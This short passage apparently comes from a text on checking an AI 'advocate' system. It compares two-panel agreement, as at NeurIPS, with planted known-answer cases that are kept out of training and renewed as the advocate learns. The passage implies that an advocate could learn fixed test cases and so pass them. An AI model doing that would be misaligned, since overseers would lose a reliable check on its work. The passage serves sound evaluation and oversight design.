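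For real cases with no known answer, a developer can compare the decisions of two separate panels, as NeurIPS did, but this misses any error both panels share. Planted cases can still catch such errors if the developer keeps these cases out of training and repeats the test with new ones as the advocate learns.
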